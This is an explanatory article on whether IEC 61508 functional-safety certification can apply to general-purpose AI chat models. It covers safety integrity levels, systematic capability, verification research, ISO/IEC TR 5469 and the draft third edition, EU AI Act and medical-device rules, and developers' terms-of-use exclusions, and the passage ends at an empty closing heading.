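# Does demanding IEC 61508-style certification of general-purpose AI models mean no deployment at all?

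## What IEC 61508 asks for that a general-purpose model lacks

IEC 61508, issued by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the parent standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. It centers on safety functions. A safety function is one specific action that brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, against one named hazard, such as shutting a valve at a set pressure. A safety integrity level, or SIL, grades from 1 to 4 how reliably that action must work. For a function that acts only on demand, SIL 2 means failing on fewer than one demand in a hundred. Suppose a developer writes to an independent assessor, asking only to certify a chat model to SIL 2. A chat model is a general-purpose model, meaning an AI model built to do many tasks and supplied without one fixed use, and the request doesn't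 name the action or the hazard that the level would apply to.

The assessor has to correct the letter before looking at any evidence, because a SIL belongs to a whole function. In the valve example, that means the pressure sensor, the logic and the valve together. Omron, which makes industrial controllers, explains in *What Is Meant By A SILn System, Subsystem Or Component?* that "SIL 2 component" is shorthand for a component that can support functions up to SIL 2. Buying one does not by itself achieve SIL 2 for any function. Software also has no SIL in isolation from the system around it, according to Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean*.

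A component can have a systematic capability, graded from SC 1 to SC 4. The grade expresses confidence that an element's defences against design faults meet the requirements of the matching SIL, for a specified element safety function, when the user applies the element as its safety manual instructs (Reeve, 2014, *Systematic Capability for Elements*). Reeve gives the example of a temperature transmitter with SC 2. That grade applies only to the function stated in its manual, which is to measure 0 to 100 °C to within 2 °C and report the value as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps.

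Even the word "certify" is slightly inaccurate. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022), guidance from an industry body, points out that IEC 61508 does not require a certificate. It does require a safety manual, and a product with a certificate but no manual does not comply. The assessor therefore rewrites the request, asking the developer to show that this model has SC 2 for a function the developer will name, under conditions the developer will write down. The developer has neither a named function nor written conditions.

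### The request, step by step

IEC 61508 organises the work into a safety lifecycle, a sequence of steps that starts with a hazard and risk analysis of specific equipment. According to Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, engineers list the hazards and decide how much risk is tolerable, then create a safety function with a target SIL for each hazard whose risk needs reducing. The level comes out of this analysis, so the "2" in the developer's letter was a guess.

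The developer can give the assessor a usage policy, reports from people who tried to make the model misbehave, and test scores for dangerous capabilities. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) examines the capability lists that Google DeepMind and OpenAI use, with entries such as cyber-attack and help with biological weapons, and concludes that in a safety engineer's terms these are neither hazards nor failure modes. The paper illustrates hazard analysis with a humanoid robot. In a care home, the robot may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so the engineers limit its force. In a factory, the people at risk are probably maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the autonomy before they start work. A general-purpose chat model has no specified setting to analyse in this way, so strictly the process stops at the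 first step. The assessor cannot get the missing content from IEC 61508 either, because, as Omron's *How Do The Requirements Of IEC 61508 Change* notes, the standard does not stipulate which functions or which integrity any given application needs.

Without hazards, there are no overall safety requirements and nothing to allocate to a safety function. Working through the later steps therefore requires a specific use. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) describes one in which an operator types "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" into a chat interface connected to a machine's control computer. The machine has a light curtain, a row of beams that a reaching arm would break. The hazard is an arm in moving machinery, and the overall safety requirement is that the machine must not run while something blocks a beam.

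The next step is to allocate the safety function. Most engineers would assign it to a hard-wired interlock and give the chat model none. If the developer insists on using the model, an assessor can evaluate it against a specific requirement: the model shall refuse any command to run the machine while the light curtain is interrupted.

The software safety requirements specification must state that function precisely enough for someone to check the software against it. *Can AI Code Be Safe?*, an article from the chip maker Analog Devices, lists sixteen properties that IEC 61508 expects evidence for, including completeness, freedom from ambiguity, predictability and repeatability. Completeness at this step means that the specification covers every safety need the earlier steps assigned to the software. For the light curtain, the developer can write a complete specification in a few lines, provided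 it includes the machine's state as an input.

That proviso matters because when safety depends on the state of the equipment, the command text alone doesn't determine the right answer, whatever the model's size. Taukoor and colleagues tested four open-weight models on fifteen pairs of cases, each with one command and two machine states that require opposite verdicts. A model that sees only the command gets identical input both times, so any fixed answer is wrong in one of the two cases, and random guessing also averages one right out of two. Without the machine state, none of the models reliably told the paired cases apart, even with the safety rules in the prompt. One always allowed the command and another always denied it. When the researchers added the state, the four models got 13, 11, 4 and 0 pairs fully right. The models were small, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, and fifteen pairs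 are few, so the scores are weak evidence of how a frontier model would do.

In the same experiment, a plain program that applied the rules to the state values got all fifteen pairs right. This was guaranteed because the same rules supplied the answer key, and the researchers say that it is no independent safety test. Still, it suggests that ordinary code will usually do when a specification is complete. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, a study of the road-vehicle standard that descends from IEC 61508, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) recommend that the standard may require conventional programming where engineers can fully specify a function. They would keep machine learning for functions that nobody can fully specify, such as recognising a pedestrian. This is a problem for developers, because the functions that really need a learned model tend to have incomplete specifications.

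Design is the next step, and here the assessor goes through tables of recommended techniques with the developer. The draft of the next edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), covers architecture, support tools, programming languages, detailed design, code and module testing. The developer can answer much of this for the training software and the servers that run the model, but the behaviour being assessed comes from the numerical weights that training produced. Khlaaf notes that the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it will learn. ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for cars, specifies 75 software techniques, of which 34 apply to individual software units. Salay and colleagues found that about 40% of those 34 do not apply to a machine-learning component. One, for example, forbids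 using a variable name twice, which has no counterpart in a trained network. The tables in IEC 61508 differ in detail but share the bias towards hand-written code.

For verification, the assessor needs to follow each requirement into the design and then into the implementation. With a conventional program for the light curtain, this chain ends at a line of code that a reviewer can read, but with the model it ends at a training set. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) tried to extend the chain by tracing high-level requirements to the training data. It reprints comments from a reviewer who praised the discussion but objected that such tracing gives no confidence that the trained network will meet the requirements. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017) found the usual fine-grained tracing from requirement to code difficult, and proposed tracing individual neurons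 to the features they respond to instead.

The developer has the most to offer in validation, the test of the finished system against its specification. It can run the model with the curtain broken as many times as the assessor likes. Black-box testing doesn't depend on how a component works inside, and Salay and colleagues found that such techniques carry over unchanged. But the assessor still lacks a reason to think that the model will respond to an untested wording of the command as it did to the tested ones. For a conventional program, the design and verification steps provide that reason, and testing adds to it.

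The last requirement is control of changes. The assessor needs to know what a modification affects in order to repeat only the affected steps. A programmer who edits one module can usually show that the rest stayed the same, but retraining doesn't confine changes in this way. Salay and colleagues warn that a changed training set can produce a network that is structurally far from the old one even if it behaves similarly, which makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier assessment. The developer could freeze one version of the model for this customer, but would then have to run it as a second product alongside a hosted chat service that keeps being improved.

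### Which obstacles come from generality

The light-curtain example removed some of the assessor's problems and left others unchanged, which gives a fairly clean way to sort them.

| What the assessor lacked | Does naming one use supply it? | Would a narrow neural network lack it too? |
|---|---|---|
| A list of hazards | Yes | No |
| A safety function and a target SIL | Yes | No |
| Operating conditions | Yes, if the model also receives the equipment's state | No |
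| A complete specification | Sometimes; hardly for perception | Often |
| A trace from requirement to implementation | No | Yes |
| Analysis that covers untested inputs | Not for a large model | Yes, though less so for small networks |
| Control over the effect of changes | Only while the developer freezes the model | Yes, after retraining |

When people say that nobody can certify a general-purpose model, they usually mean the gaps in the top three rows, which are real and stop the process first. But a pedestrian detector has a function, a hazard list and stated road conditions, and it still fails on the lower rows. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), which is about components that learn by trial and error, observes that conventional functional safety standards have traditionally failed to address machine-learned software. That criticism applies whether or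 not the software is general. So a developer who gives up generality gets past the hazard analysis but still faces the older problems in the lower rows.

The two groups interact, because generality makes the analysis problem worse as well as adding problems of its own. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows how with a counting argument. Verifying a property of a language model means showing that it holds for every input in some domain. If the domain is all token sequences up to length *n* and the vocabulary has *V* tokens, the domain holds on the order of *V* to the power *n* sequences, and a checker that treats the model as a black box may in the worst case have to query all of them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and inputs of ten tokens, that is on the order of 10^50 queries. Avoiding this requires a domain with structure that a grammar or a logical constraint can describe,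 so that the checker can reason about whole classes of inputs together. A stated use might supply that structure, but a domain of any text at all does not.

### Khlaaf's two obstacles, in 2023 and now

Khlaaf, writing for the security firm Trail of Bits, named two limits on applying software-safety methods to AI. First, models are so large, and their output so random, that engineers cannot quantify their novel failures as they do for control and instrumentation systems, which makes it hard to set a tolerable risk. Second, static analysis, formal verification and comprehensive testing, which build confidence in conventional software, do not transfer to machine-learning models, and in 2023 their equivalents were missing or still in development.

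Functional safety engineers do not quantify design faults in ordinary software either, so the lack of a failure rate is not unique to AI. Reeve states the received view that random hardware failures have measurable rates and systematic failures do not. For systematic failures, IEC 61508 therefore requires rigorous development techniques instead of a measured rate, and the techniques become more demanding as the SIL rises. A general-purpose model cannot meet this requirement because there are no working methods for analysing it. If there were, the missing failure rate would probably concern an assessor no more than it does for a valve controller's firmware.

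Researchers have made some progress on the numbers since. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, compute a proven lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. They picture all possible answers as a tree in which every branch is a next token with a known probability. An outside judge, which might be a classifier or a person, labels partial answers harmful or harmless. Once a partial answer counts as harmful, so does everything that continues it, and the whole branch's probability goes into the total. The search explores only part of the tree, and steers towards likely harm by following a direction in the model's internal activity. However poor the steering, the sum over the harmful answers it finds can never exceed the true probability:

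Σ P(**y**), over the harmful answers **y** found so far ≤ *p*

Plain random sampling is poor at bounding the probability of a harmful answer. In one example, it found no harmful answers at a low-randomness setting, so it gave a lower bound of zero.

A SIL claim needs an upper bound on how often the model fails, but the inequality gives only a lower bound. The same tree is little help in finding an upper bound, because every continuation of a harmful beginning counts as harmful, while a harmless beginning can still lead to a harmful output. Sampling does give upper bounds, at a chosen level of statistical confidence, but like the lower bound, they hold for only one prompt and are affected by any mistakes the judge makes. In the light-curtain case, each combination of wording and machine state is a new prompt.

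*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest for tools that try, within a time limit, to prove that a network's output will always meet a given condition when its input meets another, or to find a counterexample. In a typical task, the tool checks whether any alteration below a set size to one image of a handwritten digit can change the network's answer. Methods have advanced considerably since *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019), a review of 83 papers, cited one that could handle at most three layers and 64 inputs. The contest's benchmarks now include well-known image classifiers, and its winning tool handles transformers, the architecture behind chat models. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification "an open problem",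 though, and every task in the contest comes with a small specification already written, made up of an input condition and an output condition.

Verification results are sparser for models closer to chat models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) used a solver to check an explanation of how a model the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, closes quotation marks. The proof covered a modified version of the model and only a declared set of inputs, and the paper includes a counterexample from outside that set to show the proof's limits. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that classical formal methods are hard to apply directly to these models because they are random and work in natural language, and it lists scale among the open problems. Khlaaf wrote in 2023 that equivalent techniques were "yet to be developed or still underway". That still seems right, except that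 more of them are now underway. None yet covers a chat model's behaviour in a realistic use.

### Components that go on sale without a final use

A product can be certified without a known final use, as a good deal of existing safety equipment has been. Vendors sell IEC 61508-certified real-time operating systems, the software that schedules a processor's tasks, without knowing whether the buyer is building a pump or a train. Safety PLCs, the programmable controllers used in industrial plants, are sold the same way.

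Both main standards provide for components whose maker doesn't know exactly how they will be used. In IEC 61508, a "compliant item" is any item for which a supplier claims conformity with clauses of the standard, and the supplier provides a safety manual with the claim. ISO 26262 has the "safety element out of context", a component developed for no particular vehicle. Its maker assumes a set of requirements and conditions, builds to them, and passes them on for the vehicle's designers to check against the actual vehicle. For software, the 61508 Association explains that a manufacturer cannot know every safety function its product will serve or design for every possibility, so it designs on assumptions and must list them in the manual. The more flexible the product, the more detailed the manual must be. For a safety PLC, the manual must state which combinations of modules reach which SIL,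 and the Association warns that some configurations of a certified product may reach none.

On this evidence, the lack of a defined function does not by itself rule out a certificate, but working from assumptions instead can be hard. McDermid and colleagues describe a flat electric motor for vehicles, a case on which one of them advised. A car might have one motor at each wheel, one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel, a single motor driving the rear axle, or two motors driving the rear wheels. The same fault has different effects in different layouts. If a motor at one wheel cuts out, the drive becomes uneven from left to right, whereas a car with a single axle motor only loses power. An analysis out of context has to work through every layout, and they found that harder than analysing one actual design, even though the motor only turns a shaft and they listed just four layouts.

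A PLC avoids the explosion because its own behaviour is exactly specified, whatever the customer does with it. Each instruction does one defined thing within a bounded time, and the maker can document all of them. The open-ended part is the customer's program, which goes through the lifecycle separately as part of the customer's safety function. A chat model's manual could treat prompts as the equivalent of that program and tell customers to validate their own, but no one can document what every English sentence will make the model do. Customers would be validating programs written in a language without a definition.

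The certified components have other things that a model's developer would struggle to provide. Software elements have a safe state to which they revert when certain failures occur, but something has to detect the failure, and a model's fluent wrong answer comes with no error code. A manual can also exclude functions from safety-related use. Reeve reproduces a data sheet for a position sensor which states that nobody has assessed its digital communications for such use, so an integrator can use the analogue output instead. A chat model's weights offer no similar way to separate the light-curtain task from the model's other functions. Finally, an integrator must be able to check the assumptions in a manual, such as "Operating temperature −20 to +70 °C". Many developers could honestly offer little better than "Use only for questions the model answers correctly", which is useless because an integrator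 can't check it.

Running several models side by side and taking a vote does not get around this. Under the rule Reeve explains, redundancy raises systematic capability by at most one grade, however many elements vote, and only if they are sufficiently independent. The elements must also already have a grade.

### Proven in use

IEC 61508 allows three ways to demonstrate systematic capability: follow the full development lifecycle (Route 1S), show from operating history that the element is "proven in use" (Route 2S), or justify software that already exists (Route 3S). Route 3S helps little, because the justification has to address much the same properties that the lifecycle exists to produce, including completeness and predictability. Route 2S looks more promising for a popular chat model, because it allows field performance to substitute for evidence about development, and few products have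 had as much use as the leading chat models.

But the conditions for this route are narrow. According to The 61508 Association, the element must have "clearly restricted and specified functionality", and documented evidence must show that dangerous design faults are unlikely enough for the required integrity. That evidence must come from operating experience of one specific configuration, together with suitable analysis and testing. The Association says the route suits people with close access to the element in its end application, and advises buyers to challenge the maker and certifier of anything that relies on this route.

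A chat model with a billion users fails most of these criteria. Its functionality is unrestricted, so a long record of harmless essays and recipes is not evidence of how it would perform with light curtains. Its developer sees the text of a conversation but seldom learns what happened next, and so cannot count dangerous failures, as the route requires. Even a complete record would leave a gap, because a failure is dangerous only relative to some hazard, as The 61508 Association notes for hardware components, and most conversations are not tied to one.

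An operating history also applies only to the configuration that produced it. A chat model's configuration includes its weights, the standing instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation, the randomness setting and whatever tools the model can call. If any of these changes, the earlier hours belong to a different configuration. McDermid and colleagues contrast traditional safety work, which builds up to one deployment decision and gives later updates less scrutiny, with general-purpose models, which developers release and revise much faster and users adapt further after release. Unlike a valve installed ten years ago, a hosted model with ten years of service would have kept only its name.

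Freezing the model answers this last objection. An operator could download open weights, fix the prompt and settings, run the model on one kind of machine in a role where its mistakes cannot hurt anyone, and log every outcome. After enough hours, the log might begin to look like proven-in-use evidence. The claim would cover only that function, on that kind of machine, with that version, and the operator would have to restart the count to adopt an improved release. The annex on proven in use is also under revision. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), the new edition of the standard's overview of techniques, gives it new wording, explanations and examples. Voting on the text closed on 13 November 2026.

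## What standards and law say about AI components

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) observes that mature functional safety standards do not treat AI, and that some explicitly forbid it. This is close to the claim that no established standard can certify a general-purpose model. IEC 61508 is milder. Its second edition, published in 2010 and still applicable, advises against using AI for fault correction at SIL 2 and above. Fault correction here means that a program repairs errors while it runs, and a developer may still use AI for this after justifying it to the assessor. The 2010 edition doesn't ban trained models, but it has no method for assuring them.

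### The two scales in TR 5469

TR 5469 gives information but sets no requirements, so nobody can certify a system against it. It offers a way to separate how well engineers can assure an AI technique from how much safety depends on that technique, two questions that people often confuse.

The first scale has three technology classes. In class I, engineers can develop and review the AI using existing functional safety standards. In class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that would give the system the properties it needs. In class III, nobody can identify such methods. The report's introduction gives a rough idea of which techniques fall near class I. If a known scientific relationship links the inputs to the outputs, a model can be transparent and sufficiently complete, and its developer can show that it is compatible with functional safety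 requirements. If no scientific model of the behaviour exists, compatibility is hard to show, and a model whose training data miss an important case will be wrong about that case.

The second scale has usage levels, from A to D:

- **A:** the AI is inside the safety-related system. At A1 it can make the decision that carries out the function automatically. At A2 it cannot, as when it only supplies a diagnosis.
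- **B:** the AI only helps to develop the safety-related system, for instance as a programming tool.
- **C:** the AI has no part in a safety function but can affect safety indirectly.
- **D:** the AI has no part in a safety function, and separation from the safety-related system stops it from having an effect.

ISO/IEC intend the scheme for a specific application, so a model's place in it can change with the application. The example of the machine with the light curtain shows how much one chat model's place can vary.

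| Use of the model | Usage level | Technology class | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| It decides whether the machine may run while something blocks a beam | A1 | III, for a large chat model today | No known set of methods would support the safety claim |
| It drafts the interlock's code, which engineers review and test before installation | B | III for the model, but the code is ordinary software | Engineers assess the code and control errors from the tool |
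| It passes speed settings to the machine, and a separate interlock stops the machine | C, or D with enough separation | III, but the model performs no safety function | The safety claim rests on the interlock |

The class in the first row is a judgement, and someone could argue for class II. The report's chapter on verification lists the problems an assessor would have to overcome: no specification in advance, behaviours that engineers cannot separate from one another, limited test coverage, unpredictability, and drift over time. All of these are still unsolved for a large chat model. A much smaller model that handles a fixed list of commands might qualify for class II. The report also warns that continued learning in service undermines verification because the model's behaviour moves away from what engineers tested, a problem that a frozen model avoids.

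The second row is probably the most common of the three in practice, and its obstacles are much smaller. IEC 61508 already has rules for software tools, and the strictest of its three tool categories covers tools whose output can end up in the running program. The developer needs evidence that such a tool conforms to its specification or, failing that, measures to control the faults it might introduce. A chat model has no adequate specification, so the developer has to control the faults by treating its code as suspect and checking it thoroughly. According to IEC, the next edition will put new requirements for these tools in a separate annex.

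In the third row, the difference between C and D depends on whether the model's mistakes make the interlock act more often than its designers assumed. If bad commands cause this by making people reach into the machine more often, the model affects safety without performing any safety function.

### The draft third edition of IEC 61508

IEC has brought the three classes into the third edition under the name "software technology class". In February 2025 it circulated for a vote the draft of Part 1, which sets the general requirements. The draft covers class I without conditions and class II "in combination with the additional requirements provided in ISO/IEC TS 22440", a companion specification on AI.

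IEC's scope clause mentions class III only in a note that allows engineers to apply safety integrity levels to the hardware running class I, II or III algorithms. An assessor could therefore rate the processors that run a chat model, but would learn little about the model itself. The clause neither includes nor bans class III software.

The draft of Part 3, on software, doesn't match. It lists class I and then "software technology class II and III" among the algorithms to which the document applies, with no condition on either (IEC, 2025). This looks like a drafting slip, though a developer could read it as allowing chat models. Part 3 is for use only together with Parts 1 and 2, and the two drafts disagree on which clauses of Part 4 define the classes, with the numbers off by one. More importantly, the foreword to Part 3 limits everything on AI to references to outside guidance. Listing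 class III in the scope clause also doesn't provide adequate methods for it, which by definition nobody has.

The edition is not out yet. Voting on Parts 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 closed on 13 November 2026. IEC then still had Part 1 in development, with the AI clarification among its listed changes. The summary of changes for Part 3 no longer mentions AI, although the 2025 draft listed it first. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, assessors certifying to IEC 61508 work from the 2010 text, which doesn't have the classes.

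TS 22440, which takes its title from TR 5469, is also unfinished and will have three parts. ISO/IEC registered Part 1, on requirements, and Part 2, on guidance, as new projects in May 2024. ISO/IEC's record for *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* shows that Part 3, which gives examples of application, was a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026. Unlike TR 5469, Part 1 will contain requirements that an assessor can check a system against. DIN, the German standards body, describes Part 1 in its entry *Artificial intelligence* as a document to use along with the applicable functional safety standards. Part 1 covers the same situations as TR 5469: AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions around an AI system, and AI as a development tool.

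The plan for TS 22440 does not exclude language models by type, so a chat model could fail to meet the requirements only because of its properties. Under a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, the series would apply to all types of AI technology unless a passage specifies otherwise, and it would cover machine learning in particular detail.

The claim that nobody can certify a general-purpose model therefore needs narrower wording for functional safety. IEC is developing a route for class II, which a pedestrian detector or a small network that reads a sensor might well use. Class III has no route because there is a shortage of methods. A large chat model would fall into class III if it performed the safety function itself, as would a narrow model that nobody could analyse.

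### Road vehicles

The car industry has gone further. Salay and colleagues found in 2017 that much of ISO 26262 did not fit a trained component. ISO (2024) later published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, with its own conformity requirements and a clause on how the ISO 26262 series applies to AI systems. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document ISO releases for use before there is enough agreement for a full standard.

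ISO/PAS 8800 starts from safety requirements that the vehicle's designers have already assigned to the AI system. It then covers what conventional software standards leave out, such as whether the training data represent the conditions on the road and how to monitor performance after release. It addresses the obstacles described earlier that narrow neural networks share with chat models, but it relies on the vehicle to determine the hazards and the AI system's function.

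UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles first published in 2020, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its stated use. The standard prescribes no particular design technique and sets no pass mark for performance, but it lists many topics the argument has to address, including machine learning. It also calls for an independent assessment. A developer can use a trained component even if no table of approved techniques covers it, but has to explain why the evidence is good enough. This makes AI easier to use under UL 4600 than under IEC 61508, but it also leaves more to the assessor's judgement.

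Both documents allow for machine learning, but neither helps a developer who wants approval for a model on its own. UL 4600 requires an operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the vehicle is designed to work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. A language model built into a car could be part of an assessment under either document, and the result would apply to that car.

### Where IEC 61508 does not apply

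A chatbot that drafts letters for a housing office performs no safety function, so IEC 61508 has no requirements for it. IEC says the draft of Part 1 covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems "used to carry out safety functions". The chatbot controls no equipment and has no safe state to maintain. Its lack of a certificate, like a spreadsheet's, does not breach the standard.

IEC 61508 also excludes some systems that affect safety. It doesn't cover a single system that can reduce the risk to a tolerable level by itself and needs less integrity than SIL 1. It also doesn't cover hazards from the equipment itself, and IEC gives electric shock as an example.

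Misuse of chatbots is a serious concern, but IEC 61508 is poorly suited to addressing it. Someone might argue that a chatbot has a safety function if its developer trained it to refuse requests for help with weapons. Weapons are a hazard in the ordinary sense, but they fit the standard's vocabulary badly. The harm would come through a person who acts on an answer somewhere else, perhaps months later, and there is no machine for the refusal to bring to a safe state. The standard does require engineers to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions in the hazard analysis, but its scope clause leaves precautions against people who might take such actions, and policies for keeping them out, to security standards.

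Someone might object that a demand for certification would forbid every deployment of a general-purpose model. That would follow only if uncertified products had to stay off the market, and IEC 61508 contains no such rule. According to its foreword, IEC publications are recommendations for international use, and IEC itself certifies nothing. If a certificate is compulsory somewhere, a law, a regulator or a customer's contract has made it so. Being outside the standard's scope is not evidence that a system is safe, since a chatbot the standard doesn't cover can still give a lonely teenager terrible advice.

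### Approval by intended purpose in the EU

Duties under product-safety law usually depend on a product's intended purpose, meaning the use its supplier says it is for. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines this as the use that the provider of an AI system intends, including the context and conditions of use. Regulators look for it in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. Stating an intended purpose resembles the first step of the safety lifecycle, except that advertising also counts as part of the statement.

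The Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, and these do not depend on any single use. A provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The documentation must describe the model's intended tasks, which can be very broad, and the provider's acceptable-use policy. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. None of these duties requires a provider to obtain a certificate before release. European law therefore allows companies to supply general-purpose models without a fixed use, subject to these duties.

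High-risk systems must meet much heavier requirements, including risk management, logging, human oversight and suitable levels of accuracy and robustness. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that already needs third-party assessment under other EU law. It can also be high-risk because the Act lists its use in an annex. The listed uses include safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and the Act's recitals give water pressure monitoring as an example.

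Even here, the Act often doesn't require an outside certifier. For the infrastructure uses in the annex, providers assess their own systems, draw up a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. Self-assessment is much weaker than a review by an independent assessor. The Act involves an independent body mainly where the product law already requires one.

Suppose a water company puts a general-purpose assistant in charge of pressure alarms. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider. The water company would then take on all the provider's duties, including risk management, documentation and evidence of accuracy. The original supplier would have to cooperate and provide the necessary information, unless it had clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A firm that builds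 an alarm product on a bare model and sells it is the provider from the start, because the Act treats a model as a component rather than a system.

The arrangement sensibly puts the duties on the party that knows the use, although that party usually knows least about the model. The water company can test the alarms, but it didn't choose the training data and may learn of a new model version only from a notice. The Act tries to deal with this by requiring a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components. It is hard to predict how much detail a large developer would give a small customer under such an agreement.

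Duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the uses listed in the annex and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in 2026 the Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Systems on the market before those dates are mostly exempt from the high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly. So the water company could install its assistant in 2026 and have no high-risk duties under the Act for the time being, although water safety laws would still apply.

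The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning on a short list of products that manufacturers cannot assess alone. They must involve a notified body, which is an independent assessor designated by a member state. A model that replaced the light curtain's interlock might belong on that list, though whether a frozen model counts as self-evolving is open to argument. Either way, the legislators expected learned safety components to exist and chose to require third-party assessment rather than ban them.

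### Language models as medical devices

In medicine, whether a language model is regulated as a medical device depends on the purpose its manufacturer claims for it. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. The recitals add that general-purpose software is not a device even when people use it in a healthcare setting. A hospital can therefore use a chat model to draft appointment letters without involving a medical regulator. If a company sells the same model as a tool for choosing treatments, the model is a device, and a notified body will normally have to review it because it informs treatment decisions.

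At least one product built on a language model has been certified. Prof. Valmed, a German tool that uses a language model to answer clinicians' questions from a curated collection of medical documents, obtained a European certificate in 2025 as a class IIb medical device, the second-highest of the four main risk classes. The certificate covers the product's stated medical use by clinicians, not the model's other abilities, such as writing poetry or code. It also differs from a SIL, because a doctor can disregard the tool's advice, while a safety function has to work even when nobody is there to notice a mistake.

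There is little guidance for such products. ISO/TS 24971-2 (ISO, 2026), published in June 2026, covers how to apply ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, to machine learning, but it excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. Makers of those devices still have to manage risk. ISO 14971 is general enough for them to use, but they have to work out for themselves how it applies to a system that writes free text. The exclusion is a little odd, since one language model already has a certificate in this field. The plan for TS 22440, by contrast, includes language models in principle but offers no proven method for them.

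In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also begins with intended use. A product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and the agency can infer that intent from labels, advertising and statements by the company's representatives. The FDA can therefore treat a product as a device despite a disclaimer on its website if sales staff promote it to hospitals for one of those uses.

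Since 2016, American law has excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device. The software must serve health professionals and let them independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The exclusion doesn't cover software that advises patients directly. The review condition is awkward for language models because they can generate a fluent rationale for any recommendation, and that rationale may not show the real basis of the answer. A tool that shows the guideline passage it relied on has a better case for exclusion than one that provides only a generated explanation.

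The FDA also has a partial answer to the problem of updates. A manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes along with the device, describing what it will change, how it will test each change and how it will judge the effect. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. This suits a company that retrains its own model on a schedule, but it is much less useful to one that rents a hosted model, because that model's developer decides when it changes and is not a party to the plan.

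### What exclusions in terms of use achieve

Developers can shape the intended purpose through their terms of use, and several exclude or restrict safety-critical applications. The acceptable-use policy for Llama 3, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, prohibits the operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies and heavy machinery. Google's cloud terms bar customers from activities in which a failure could be expected to cause death, injury or environmental damage, such as air traffic control and life support. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 are less absolute and prohibit automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, medicine and the safety components of products.

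These clauses have some legal effect. They are evidence that the developer did not intend the excluded use, so a customer who uses the model that way is more likely to count as the provider or manufacturer. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a clear exclusion of high-risk uses releases the original supplier from the duty to help the new provider comply. The clauses also give a hosted service grounds to close an account.

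An exclusion in a developer's standard contract can also make certification harder. An integrator who wants to use a model in an assessed function needs the developer's cooperation, including documentation, notice of changes and preferably a version that stays fixed. If the contract forbids that use, the integrator has to negotiate a different one or find another model. By excluding such uses, some developers have already accepted, at least in their contracts, that their own products should stay out of safety-critical equipment.

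A clause in the terms of use does much less about the hazard itself. TR 5469 puts inherently safe design first among ways to reduce risk, followed by guards and protective devices, and then information for users. The clause belongs in the last group, and it is weak even there, because the plant operator typing commands may never have seen the contract that the purchasing department accepted. ISO/IEC also describe risk assessment as covering both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. A developer that sells a capable assistant to industrial companies can foresee that somebody will connect it to a machine.

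Enforcement depends on how the developer supplies the model. The developer of a hosted service can monitor traffic for prohibited uses, although a request to set a speed to 100 RPM looks much the same whether it concerns a simulation, a desk fan or a press. Meta can end a licence for its open-weight models but cannot get the downloaded files back.

Exclusions also don't fully protect developers against claims from injured people. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. Courts applying it will consider reasonably foreseeable use when they decide whether a product was defective, and a contract cannot remove a developer's liability to an injured person under the directive. A maintenance worker injured by a machine, for example, never agreed to the model's terms of use. The developer could still argue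 that its model was not defective or that the customer's changes caused the defect. The exclusion would support that argument but not settle it.

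## The case for keeping general-purpose models out of safety-critical use

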